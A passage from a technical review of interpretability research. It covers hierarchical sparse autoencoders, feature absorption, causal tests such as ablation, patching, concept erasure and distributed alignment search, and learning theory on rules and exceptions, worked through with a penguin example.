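Because the two distortions have opposite signs, they can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues multiply the loss of each level m by a weight β_m:

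loss = Σ β_m (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λ S_m)

In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. A weight of zero gives an ordinary SAE, with absorption, and a very large weight gives hedging. In Gemma-2-2B, with five levels from 128 to 32,768 latents, the best results on sparse probing and feature splitting came from giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. But one weight can't always balance every parent and child, because the amount of hedging depends on how often the child occurs. A weight that works for common birds may be wrong for penguins.

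### Trees

Other designs assign each specific latent to a general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. Each general latent, for a concept such as "dog", has its own small SAE for more specific concepts, such as "corgi" and "greyhound".

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange latents in levels and let a child activate only when its parent does:

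f*_child = f_child if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss adds up the error after each level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. If x̂_t is the contribution from level t alone,

loss = Σ over levels l of ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂_l)‖²

During training, the method periodically reassigns unused child latents to parents whose inputs have a high total loss. A latent can also attach to the root of the tree, where it needs no parent.

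Joint activation is weak evidence that two concepts are related. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times and dates was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" was active. Another latent was active on about 20% of all words, which made it a "parent" of almost anything. Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect the inputs on which the child is active, take its direction d*, and compute

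score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the decoder columns. The score is high only if both latents point partly toward the child concept. The politics latent and its supposed parent scored low.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,600 latents and 32 to 80 active at a time, Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka SAEs and matched them on absorption. They also had many more parent-child pairs in which both latents were among the five closest to the probe direction. But some pairs in the tree fail the reconstruction condition, and the rigid structure leaves many latents unused.

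### Matching pursuit

A matching-pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted the method from signal processing. The encoder starts with a remainder r equal to the activation x and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose decoder column d has the largest dot product with r.
2. Add r · d to that latent's activation.
3. Subtract (r · d)d from r.

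Suppose a penguin is at (1, 0.8) and the dictionary has a bird latent along (1, 0) and a penguin latent along (0, 1). The encoder picks the bird latent first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 0.8), and then picks the penguin latent. Each subtraction leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent just chosen. This suits a hierarchy in which a child concept adds a component perpendicular to its parent, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts.

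Absorption is still possible with this algorithm. If the dictionary also contains (0.71, 0.71), that latent scores 1.27 on this penguin, compared with 1 for the bird latent, so the algorithm picks it first and leaves a remainder of only (0.1, −0.1). Training may therefore favor such a latent when few steps are available.

The evidence on matching-pursuit SAEs is mixed. Costa and colleagues used artificial data with 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. When siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities between siblings. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents, and Matryoshka SAEs distorted the similarities. But on GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs had clearly more absorption than TopK SAEs, although they had the best reconstruction of any design tested. Costa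 and colleagues present their SAE as a tool for one kind of structure and do not claim that it is better in general.

### Concepts with several parents

A penguin is both a bird and a sea animal, but a tree allows it only one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, developed the adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE), in which a latent can have any number of parents, including none. It accepts a set of parents P for a child c if the set meets three conditions:

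- All the latents in P are active on a large enough share of the inputs that activate c.
- Together they approximate the child's contribution to the reconstruction, and do so better than any smaller subset or any other set of the same size.
- Adding c to P reduces the reconstruction error, so the child is not redundant.

With z for a latent's activation and d for its decoder column, the score for the second condition is

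S = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

where the sum runs over the parents and E is the average over inputs that activate the child. The training loss adds a term that rewards these relations to the usual reconstruction error. The method then rebuilds the graph from the updated dictionary and repeats the cycle until both settle.

A separate step tries to undo absorption. It splits the child latent's decoder column into parts along its parents and a remainder, then moves the parts along the parents to the parent latents. Suppose a penguin latent along (0.71, 0.71) has an activation of 1.41. The step moves an activation of 1 to the bird latent, which lies along (1, 0), and leaves the penguin latent with an activation of 1 along (0, 1). The reconstruction stays the same.

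Applying this step once to a finished SAE cut the absorption score from 42.1% to 28.1%. The first condition may explain why the score didn't fall further. If absorption is complete, the bird latent is never active at the same time as the penguin latent, so the method can't identify the bird latent as a parent.

### Absorption and reconstruction compared

All results below are for Gemma-2-2B. The first two rows come from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which used layer 12 and 65,536 latents. The other rows come from Shen and colleagues, who used layer 13. Their final AG-SAE had 30,720 latents, and the other hierarchical designs had matched dictionary sizes. HSAE, by Luo and colleagues, is a different design from H-SAE.

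| Design | Active latents | Absorption | Variance explained | Valid relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (layer 12) | 40 | 49% | 72% | not tested |
| Matryoshka (layer 12) | 40 | 5% | 70% | not tested |
| BatchTopK (layer 13) | 50 | 51.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka (layer 13) | 50 | 12.7% | 68.0% | 25.4% |
| HSAE (layer 13) | 50 | 10.2% | 66.5% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE (layer 13) | 41 | 5.1% | 66.3% | 18.8% |
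| AG-SAE (layer 13) | 50 | 9.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Every hierarchical design greatly reduces absorption and worsens reconstruction by at most two percentage points. At layer 13, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better than ordinary ones. Their five levels added about 50% to training time in the layer 12 experiment. In the broader tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at typical sparsity, and their lead grew as the dictionaries got wider.

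The last column gives the share of parent–child relations that passed three tests: the relation still held on new data, the child added something to its parents, and a language model judged the relation meaningful without knowing which method produced it. Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest valid relations, so a low absorption score doesn't show that a hierarchy is right. AG-SAE scored highest partly because two of the three tests resemble the conditions it uses to choose parents. The language model judged 77% of AG-SAE's single-parent relations meaningful, compared with 69% when the researchers ran a similar search on an ordinary SAE.

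Nesting doesn't make latents stable across training runs either. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) trained seven 65,000-latent Matryoshka SAEs in sequence on Gemma-2-2B. After each run they kept the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were kept after both of the last two runs. Even this number overstates how many latents the SAEs rediscovered, because each new run started with the encoder rows of the latents kept from the previous one.

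### Learned hierarchies in image models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs on representations from three image encoders. For designs without a built-in hierarchy, the researchers linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active on a large enough share of the child's inputs.

Ordinary TopK SAEs did fairly well, with about a third of their latents forming a hierarchy in which siblings were similar and children were more specific than their parents. But when a parent and child were both active, the parent's activation tended to be weaker when the child's was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and it persisted in Matryoshka SAEs. They attribute it to SAE training because the trends were similar for all three encoders. But their measures compare latents only with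 one another, so a weaker parent latent could also reflect a weaker signal in the encoder itself.

The designs with the most explicit structure did not produce the best hierarchies. H-SAE's parent and child latents were active together, as the design requires, but the children were no more specific than the parents. Matching pursuit produced no links on CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. Only a Matryoshka variant that nests the limit on active latents, instead of the dictionary size, produced a hierarchy with many latents beyond the second level. These results cover only images, and some of the designs may do better on text.

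In that deeper hierarchy, the children of a latent for birds included one for angels, probably because angels have wings, so a child in a learned hierarchy need not be a member of its parent's category. Another latent, for eggs, was a child of one for chickens. An encoder can detect an egg in a picture without strong evidence that a chicken laid it, so a child latent can reasonably be more active than its parent.

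### If the network drops the parent

Grandien and colleagues require a parent to be active whenever its child is, and count any failure as a defect of the dictionary. In the artificial data used in the Matryoshka and AG-SAE papers, a child likewise never occurs without its parents. The standard absorption scores include only words for which a probe detects the general concept. These experiments therefore show how well a design keeps a parent latent active when the parent signal is present, but not whether the latent stays off when the network has dropped that signal. The claims that follow about the second case are inferred from the loss functions.

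Suppose a network puts robins at (1, 0) and penguins at (0, 1), with no bird signal for penguins. If a Tree SAE has made its penguin latent a child of its bird latent, the penguin latent can't activate while the bird latent is off. The squared error is then 1 at each of two levels, or 2 in total. If the bird latent falsely activates at 0.05 on penguins, the penguin latent can activate and the total falls to about 1.005. Training would therefore favour the false activation, provided the limit on active latents doesn't remove it. An analyst would then conclude that the network represents penguins as birds. The time latent's weak activation on political words looks similar, but this similarity doesn't show that the tree caused the activation. Attaching the penguin latent to the root would avoid the problem.

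The reconstruction condition may not show whether a latent is a real parent of a concept, because d* is a direction for reading the concept. In the network above, a probe for penguins could point along (0, 1), which would give the bird latent a score of 0 and correctly reject it. But if penguins are at (1, 1), a probe that separates them from robins could also point along (0, 1), and the bird latent would be wrongly rejected even though it is a real parent. The difference between the average activation for penguins and for ordinary text would be a better choice of d*, because it keeps the bird component when there is one.

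Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs have no such gate. If penguins are at (0, 1), activating the bird latent would only add error, so it should stay off. AG-SAE can also leave the penguin latent without a parent. A bird latent that is inactive on penguins is therefore better evidence that the network dropped the bird signal if it comes from a Matryoshka SAE than if it comes from an ordinary SAE. Absorption could still explain the inactivity, since Matryoshka SAEs have absorption scores of 5% to 13%.

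Researchers could test all the designs on artificial data in which some children lack the parent's direction, and count how often the parent latent still activates on those children.

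## Causal tests for a separate exception feature

A probe or a dictionary can show that a network's activations distinguish penguins from other birds, but not that the network uses this difference to answer "Can a penguin fly?" Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes something from an activation. To ablate a direction, given as a vector u of length 1, an experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it:

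x′ = x − (x · u)u

To ablate one latent of a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter subtracts only what that latent contributes, which is its activation z times its decoder column d:

x′ = x − zd

On inputs where the latent is inactive, ablating it changes nothing, but ablating its direction may still change a lot.

Removing any large vector might disturb the output, so an ablation needs a control. Liu and Deng compared ablating the chosen latent with ablating another latent of matched size that was active at the same position. The chosen latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

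Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. The experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably helps to recall locations. Patching can also be limited to one direction v of length 1. To patch from input A into input B:

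x_B′ = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

The small network described earlier puts robins at (1, 0) and penguins at (1, 1), with the readout (2, −3) for flying. Patching from a robin into a penguin along (0, 1) changes (1, 1) to (1, 0) and raises the flight score from −1 to 2.

### Linear erasure

A network may hold traces of a concept along several directions. Linear erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier with weights w and removes the direction it uses:

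x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²)w

INLP then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word embeddings. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might still use a concept after linear erasure.

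Repeated rounds can also destroy unrelated information. In the earlier example, the activation is αs + βd, with s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), where α is the concept and β is a distractor. The first classifier uses the direction (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves (α/2 + β)(1, 1). This still depends on α, so a second round removes (1, 1), which erases β along with α.

*LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. It proves that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess exactly when members and non-members have the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

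x′ = x − [θ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / θ · Σ⁻¹θ] θ

Here θ is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The fraction gives the concept's strength along the reading direction, Σ⁻¹θ, and the formula subtracts that amount along the writing direction, θ. In the example above, with a mean of zero, the strength along (1, −1) is α, and subtracting α(1, 0) leaves (β, β), with the distractor intact.

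*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference of means erased gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which applies erasure at every layer in turn because a later layer could otherwise compute the concept again.

### Distributed alignment search

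Patching along a direction requires a direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns one from the effects of patching. The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a small program, such as "it flies if it is a bird and not an exception". DAS then learns a rotation R of the activation space and swaps the first k rotated coordinates between two inputs:

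x_B′ = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of Rx_A, other coordinates of Rx_B)

Training adjusts only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. The goal is for the network's output after the swap to match the program's output when the corresponding variable changes. If the k coordinates hold the "exception" variable, copying their values from a penguin input into a robin input should produce "can't fly". Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result. Boundless DAS, a later version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of coordinates.

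Geiger and colleagues show that a subspace can pass this test without representing what its label suggests. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word. DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with 100% interchange accuracy. But a second rotation split that subspace into the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them. A subspace for "exception to flying" might likewise encode only the word "penguin". Training the search on penguins and ostriches and testing it on kiwis would show whether the subspace holds a shared signal for flightless birds or only a record of individual words.

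### A test in six steps

These tools can be combined into one test for a separate penguin feature. The table after the steps lists the test's predicted results for three small networks described earlier. The first network keeps the bird signal and has a dedicated override, with penguins at (1, 1). The second drops the bird signal and puts penguins at (0, 1). The third keeps the bird signal but distributes the override across four properties that penguins share with some other birds.

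1. **Test persistence.** Fit the bird direction on typical birds and non-birds, without any penguins, and then read it on penguins. If penguins score about as high as robins, the bird signal has persisted.

2. **Look for a candidate override.** Remove the bird direction from the activations and look for a direction or latent that still separates penguins from typical birds. Without this removal, the second network gives a misleading result. The difference between its penguins and robins is (−1, 1), and patching along that direction from a robin into a penguin gives (1, 0), which scores 2. The patch seems to lift an override from a surviving bird signal, but it has actually supplied the bird signal itself.

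3. **Ablate the candidate on penguins.** If it was overriding a surviving bird signal, the answer should return to "flies".

4. **Repeat without the candidate's bird component.** This matters mainly for latents, because absorption can put the bird direction into a penguin latent. In the first network, ablating such a latent removes (1, 1) and leaves a score of 0, just as in the second network, which had no bird signal to begin with. Projecting the bird direction out of the latent's decoder column first means that the ablation removes only (0, 1), and the score returns to 2. (Chanin and colleagues used the same projection on the latent for "short".)

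5. **Check other birds, then ablate the bird direction.** Ablating the candidate should not affect other birds, including ones that resemble penguins. The experimenter should ablate the direction here and not just the latent, because a latent that is inactive on mallards can't affect them. Ablating the bird direction should have the reverse pattern, so that robins lose the answer "flies" and penguins remain flightless.

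6. **Repeat with other dictionaries.** Train SAEs of several widths from different random seeds, and check whether the candidate and its effects reappear.

| Step and measurement | Bird signal kept, dedicated override | Bird signal dropped | Bird signal kept, distributed override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bird reading on a penguin (robin = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Candidate | penguin coordinate | penguin coordinate | mixture of four shared properties |
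| 3. Penguin's flight score, whole latent ablated | −1 → 0 | −3 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| 4. Penguin's flight score, bird component spared | −1 → 2 | −3 → 0 | −1 → 2 |
| 5. Mallard's flight score, candidate direction ablated | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 1.25 → 2 |
| 5. Robin's flight score, bird direction ablated | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| 5. Penguin's flight score, bird direction ablated | −1 → −3 | −3 → −3 | −1 → −3 |
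| 6. Across dictionaries | same direction should recur | same direction should recur | one latent in some, several shared ones in others |

Steps 1 and 4 identify the network that has dropped the bird signal. Only the mallard in step 5 clearly distinguishes a dedicated override from a distributed one. A robin could not be used for this because it has none of the four shared properties. The prediction for step 6 is less certain than the others because an SAE may combine shared properties into one latent at every width.

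In these networks, a score of 0 means no answer either way. A language model has no such neutral point, so the experimenter needs to measure one, for instance by asking the model whether an invented animal can fly. Otherwise, an ablation that only destroys information about the penguin could look like a return to the default. Robins are also an imperfect test of the default, because a model may have memorised that robins fly, so it is better to use an invented species that the prompt describes only as a bird.

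### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can change a network's output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

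Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, even though neither unit it changes does the copying.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model's task was to predict the name at the end of a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone, the correct name is "Mary", which has appeared only once. They used DAS to find directions that encode the order of the names, and measured how much patching reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

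| What the patch changes | Feed-forward block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the feed-forward block depends heavily on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

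Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction fail. In the copying network, the third unit's own direction keeps only 20% of its effect after the removal. In GPT-2, patching along the best direction produced the predicted name 4% of the time in the feed-forward block and 70% of the time in the residual stream, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues for learning and testing each direction on the same pair of facts in a separate experiment on factual recall.

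Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because three components that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer. But both groups get much stronger results in the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues recommend working there. A test on penguins should also use the residual stream, patch the whole activation for comparison, and use different exceptions to learn the direction and to test it.

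### Backup mechanisms

An ablation can also miss a real override. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) showing that normally inactive later components can compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one. Suppose a later component adds (0, 1) to a penguin's activation only when the original penguin signal is missing. Ablating that signal in step 3 would leave the final flight score at −1, and the experimenter would wrongly reject the candidate.

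One control repeats the ablation while holding later components at their values from the unedited run, so that they can't compensate. If the ablation has a large effect with these components held fixed but little effect otherwise, they probably act as a backup. The opposite result would suggest that the override acts through them.

### Erasure that removes too much or too little

Erasing one concept can damage another that often occurs with it. Suppose a network has a bird feature along (1, 0) and a flying feature along (0, 1). Flying is present in 80% of texts about birds and 10% of other texts. The difference of means for "bird" is then (1, 0.7), and LEACE subtracts along that vector. After the erasure, the network may stop answering that a robin flies, partly because LEACE has removed the flying feature directly.

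*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an alternative, SPLINCE, that erases a concept but preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, here flying. A simpler control is to test whether erasing "bird" changes the model's answer about whether bats can fly. If it does, the erasure has probably damaged the representation of flying.

Erasure can also leave the concept detectable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be undetectable across a whole dataset of professions but detectable among nurses. They therefore train each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. An erasure fitted on all animals could similarly leave a signal that separates penguins from seals, which a new probe trained only on Antarctic animals would detect.

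### Plausible latents in untrained networks

SAEs can also produce convincing latents from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent and used it to predict where the latent was active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was larger in the smallest models. When the researchers instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, accuracy fell to near chance.

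In random networks, the latents tended to respond to one word or a few words at every depth, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had latents for "trainers" and "papers" before any training. A latent that responds only to the word "penguin" could therefore reflect only the input. The control is to train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the network and see whether a similar latent appears.

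In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but fixed part of each SAE at its random starting values, or kept it close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches one of the network's features, and step 3 should include a partly random SAE for comparison.

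Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. SAEs would therefore tend to miss a feature for a rare exception, so step 2 should also compare labelled penguins and typical birds directly.

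DAS needs a similar baseline. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not control the output of small networks, but it had more success as the hidden layer grew far larger than the input, because larger layers gave it more random structure to search.

The wording of the question can also affect the results. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They first excluded latents that mainly tracked superficial properties such as prompt format or answer order. Changing the remaining latents in the question and answer options shifted the models' preferences more than changing randomly chosen active latents did. But the answers rarely changed, and the direction of the effect varied with prompt format and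 answer order. Step 3 should therefore use several wordings of the question about flying, with randomly chosen active latents as a control for each.

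## Why learning theory expects rules and exceptions to separate, or not

Causal tests can show how one trained network handles an exception. Learning theory is about whether training tends to separate exceptions from rules, and the oldest dispute over this is about English verbs.

### The past-tense debate

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that turned verb stems into past-tense forms without any explicit rule. In the modern restatement by Kirov and Cotterell (2018), *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, the network divided a word into overlapping groups of three sounds and described each group by phonetic features, such as "vowel" or "unvoiced". A single layer of weights, shared by all verbs, then mapped the features of the stem to the features of the past tense. Features common to many stems could promote "-ed"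 while the features of "go" worked against it, so the override for "went" would be distributed across these shared weights.

The network got only about 67% of stems correct, according to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025). Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people use two mechanisms, a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb and a memory that supplies the irregular forms. In terms of features, their claim is that exceptions have a dedicated override. They also criticized how the network encoded words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain exactly the same groups of three sounds, so the network could not distinguish them.

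The best evidence for two mechanisms comes from unfamiliar verbs and children's mistakes. Children readily form "wugged" from the invented verb "wug", and they say "comed" for "came", but they rarely make the opposite mistake, such as "pang" for "pinged". A rule that applies whenever memory fails to supply a form would explain this asymmetry. Some studies also report speakers who have trouble with only the regular or only the irregular verbs, though other researchers dispute those results. *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* notes that irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing", "ring" and "spring", and that children sometimes extend a family's pattern, as in "brang", so the memory need not be a plain list.

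The best evidence for a single mechanism is that regular verbs don't behave as a pure rule predicts. Children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and a verb's sound and meaning affect how people use it, as in network models. According to McClelland and Patterson, children would acquire a pure rule suddenly and apply it regardless of sound or meaning. Many irregular verbs are also partly regular. "Felt" and "told" change the vowel but end in a "t" or "d" sound, as regular past tenses do. A single network can use the same weights for that ending in both kinds of verb, whereas a separate memory for irregular verbs has to store it again for each one.

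Later networks fixed many of the original model's faults but did not settle the dispute. Kirov and Cotterell trained a recurrent network, which reads and writes a word one sound at a time, and it was almost perfect on regular verbs absent from its training data. Ma and Gao (2022) trained transformers on about 4,000 verbs in *How do we get there?*. The transformers got more than 93% of unseen regular verbs right, but at most 22% of unseen irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is unsurprising, because a past tense like "went" can't be predicted from "go".

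Ma and Gao found that accuracy on regular verbs depended mainly on how many different regular verbs were in the training data, while accuracy on irregular verbs depended more on how often each one appeared. They take this as a sign that the models represent regularity to some degree. When they balanced the two kinds in training and had a model label each verb as regular or irregular before inflecting it, the model labelled 77% of regular and 79% of irregular verbs correctly. But its accuracy on irregular past tenses was 24% with the label and 23% without, so there is little sign that distinguishing the two kinds helped it produce the right form.

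Networks also generalise differently from people. Beser (2021), in *Falling Through the Gaps*, tested them on 63 Russian verbs that lack a form for "I" in the present tense. Native speakers struggle to supply one, but both recurrent networks and transformers produced one. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for Spanish verbs such as *poner*, whose forms *pongo* and *ponga* share an unusual stem. These results count against networks as models of human learning. They are weaker evidence about how a network stores exceptions, because a network could have separate mechanisms for rules and exceptions and still generalise differently from people.

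Conversely, a network that inflects every verb correctly might contain a rule and a separate memory. Pinker and Prince's side saw this early. In *Harnad's questions, longer version*, they deny ever having claimed that such networks are in principle unable to learn the past-tense rule. Prince and Pinker (1988) add that a device flexible enough to learn anything explains nothing until someone identifies the rules it implements. Kirov and Cotterell acknowledge that they can't tell whether their network has two separable paths.

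*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) offers a little evidence from inside a model. Ablating several attention heads sharply reduced performance on both ordinary and irregular verbs. But those heads may handle something every verb needs, such as finding the subject, while another component produces the irregular form. Looking back after 25 years of the debate, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won.

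### Three flying birds and a penguin

The mathematics is exact for a much simpler kind of network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no nonlinearity:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The input x identifies an item, such as a robin, and ŷ lists its predicted properties. Two matrices in a row can compute nothing that a single matrix couldn't, but they learn in a different order. To find that order, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of items and properties into a sum of patterns:

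table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v gives a loading for every item, u gives a loading for every property, and s is the pattern's overall strength. If the weights start out small and random, the time needed to learn a pattern is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength. The network therefore learns strong patterns first. In hierarchical data these are the broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants.

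Suppose there are three flying birds and a penguin. "Has feathers" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and "flies" is (1, 1, 1, 0). This table has two patterns, with strengths of about 2.56 and 0.68. If ε is 0.001, the network learns the first by about 3.1τ and the second by about 9.6τ. In between, it relies almost entirely on the first pattern. The two patterns contribute the following amounts to each prediction:

| Prediction | First pattern | Second pattern | Total |
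|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin has feathers | 0.58 | +0.42 | 1 |
| Penguin flies | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Each other bird has feathers | 1.08 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Each other bird flies | 0.91 | +0.09 | 1 |

When the network has learned only the first pattern, it gives the penguin a score of 0.49 for flying, although no training example showed a flying penguin. The score falls to 0 as the second pattern develops. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations, and compare them to young children's belief that worms have bones. A network with a single weight matrix never makes these errors, because its patterns all grow in proportion to one another and the two contributions to the penguin's flying score cancel throughout training.

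The second pattern loads about 0.95 on the penguin and 0.17, with the opposite sign, on each of the other birds. It is mostly an exception feature, but it also contributes to normal bird traits. Removing it would lower the other birds' scores for flying from 1 to 0.91 and the penguin's score for feathers from 1 to 0.58.

The purity of the exception feature depends on the data. With 99 flying birds and one penguin, the same calculation gives a loading of 0.999 on the penguin and 0.005 on each other bird, so a rarer exception gets a cleaner feature, although the network still learns it late. If an ostrich is added to the original four birds, the second pattern loads 0.64 on both the penguin and the ostrich, which makes it a feature for flightless birds in general. By the same reasoning, "sing" and "ring" should share a feature, and another feature should load mostly on "go".

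As with the probes discussed earlier, the penguin's bird signal can look weak or full-strength depending on the direction used to read it. In the hidden layer, an item's coordinate for each pattern is √s times its loading, which puts the flying birds at (0.88, −0.14) and the penguin at (0.48, 0.79). Along the first coordinate, the penguin has only 54% of the other birds' signal. But the output for "has feathers" uses another direction, (1.22, 0.53), along which all four birds score exactly 1. Saxe and colleagues show that training from small weights fixes the hidden layer only up to an arbitrary rotation, so a pattern need not belong to a particular unit and may involve every unit.

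In noisy data, the network may never learn a small pattern. Saxe and colleagues consider a group of K₀ items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden among N₀ items and N_f properties. The network learns the group only if its coherence is above 1:

C = SNR × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more often the group's members have those properties than other items do. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a group of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. A lone exception would need about 1,265 distinctive properties for the network to learn it.

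### The same order in a nonlinear network

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence in small networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. The networks sorted eight artificial insects into two classes. One feature, such as wing shape, correctly classified six of the insects, and the other two were exceptions. Early in training, the hidden layer represented the exceptions as if they followed the rule, and accuracy on them fell below chance. The exceptions later moved apart along a second axis. Networks whose representations ended up with more dimensions classified the exceptions more accurately (correlation of 0.70).

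Gradually introducing the exceptions increased their separation along this second axis but made no detectable difference along the rule axis. This fits the idea that exceptions get their own direction after the rule, but it is weaker evidence for a direction used only to override the rule. Rubruck and colleagues defined the exception axis as the line between the two exceptions, after removing any overlap with the rule axis. Separation along it therefore shows that a network has learned to tell those two insects apart, and the six ordinary insects could also differ along it.

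### Why a learner can't ignore rare cases

A learner could keep things simple by learning the rule and getting the exceptions wrong. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that this is costly when data have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of case that together make up a substantial share. Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

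mem = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

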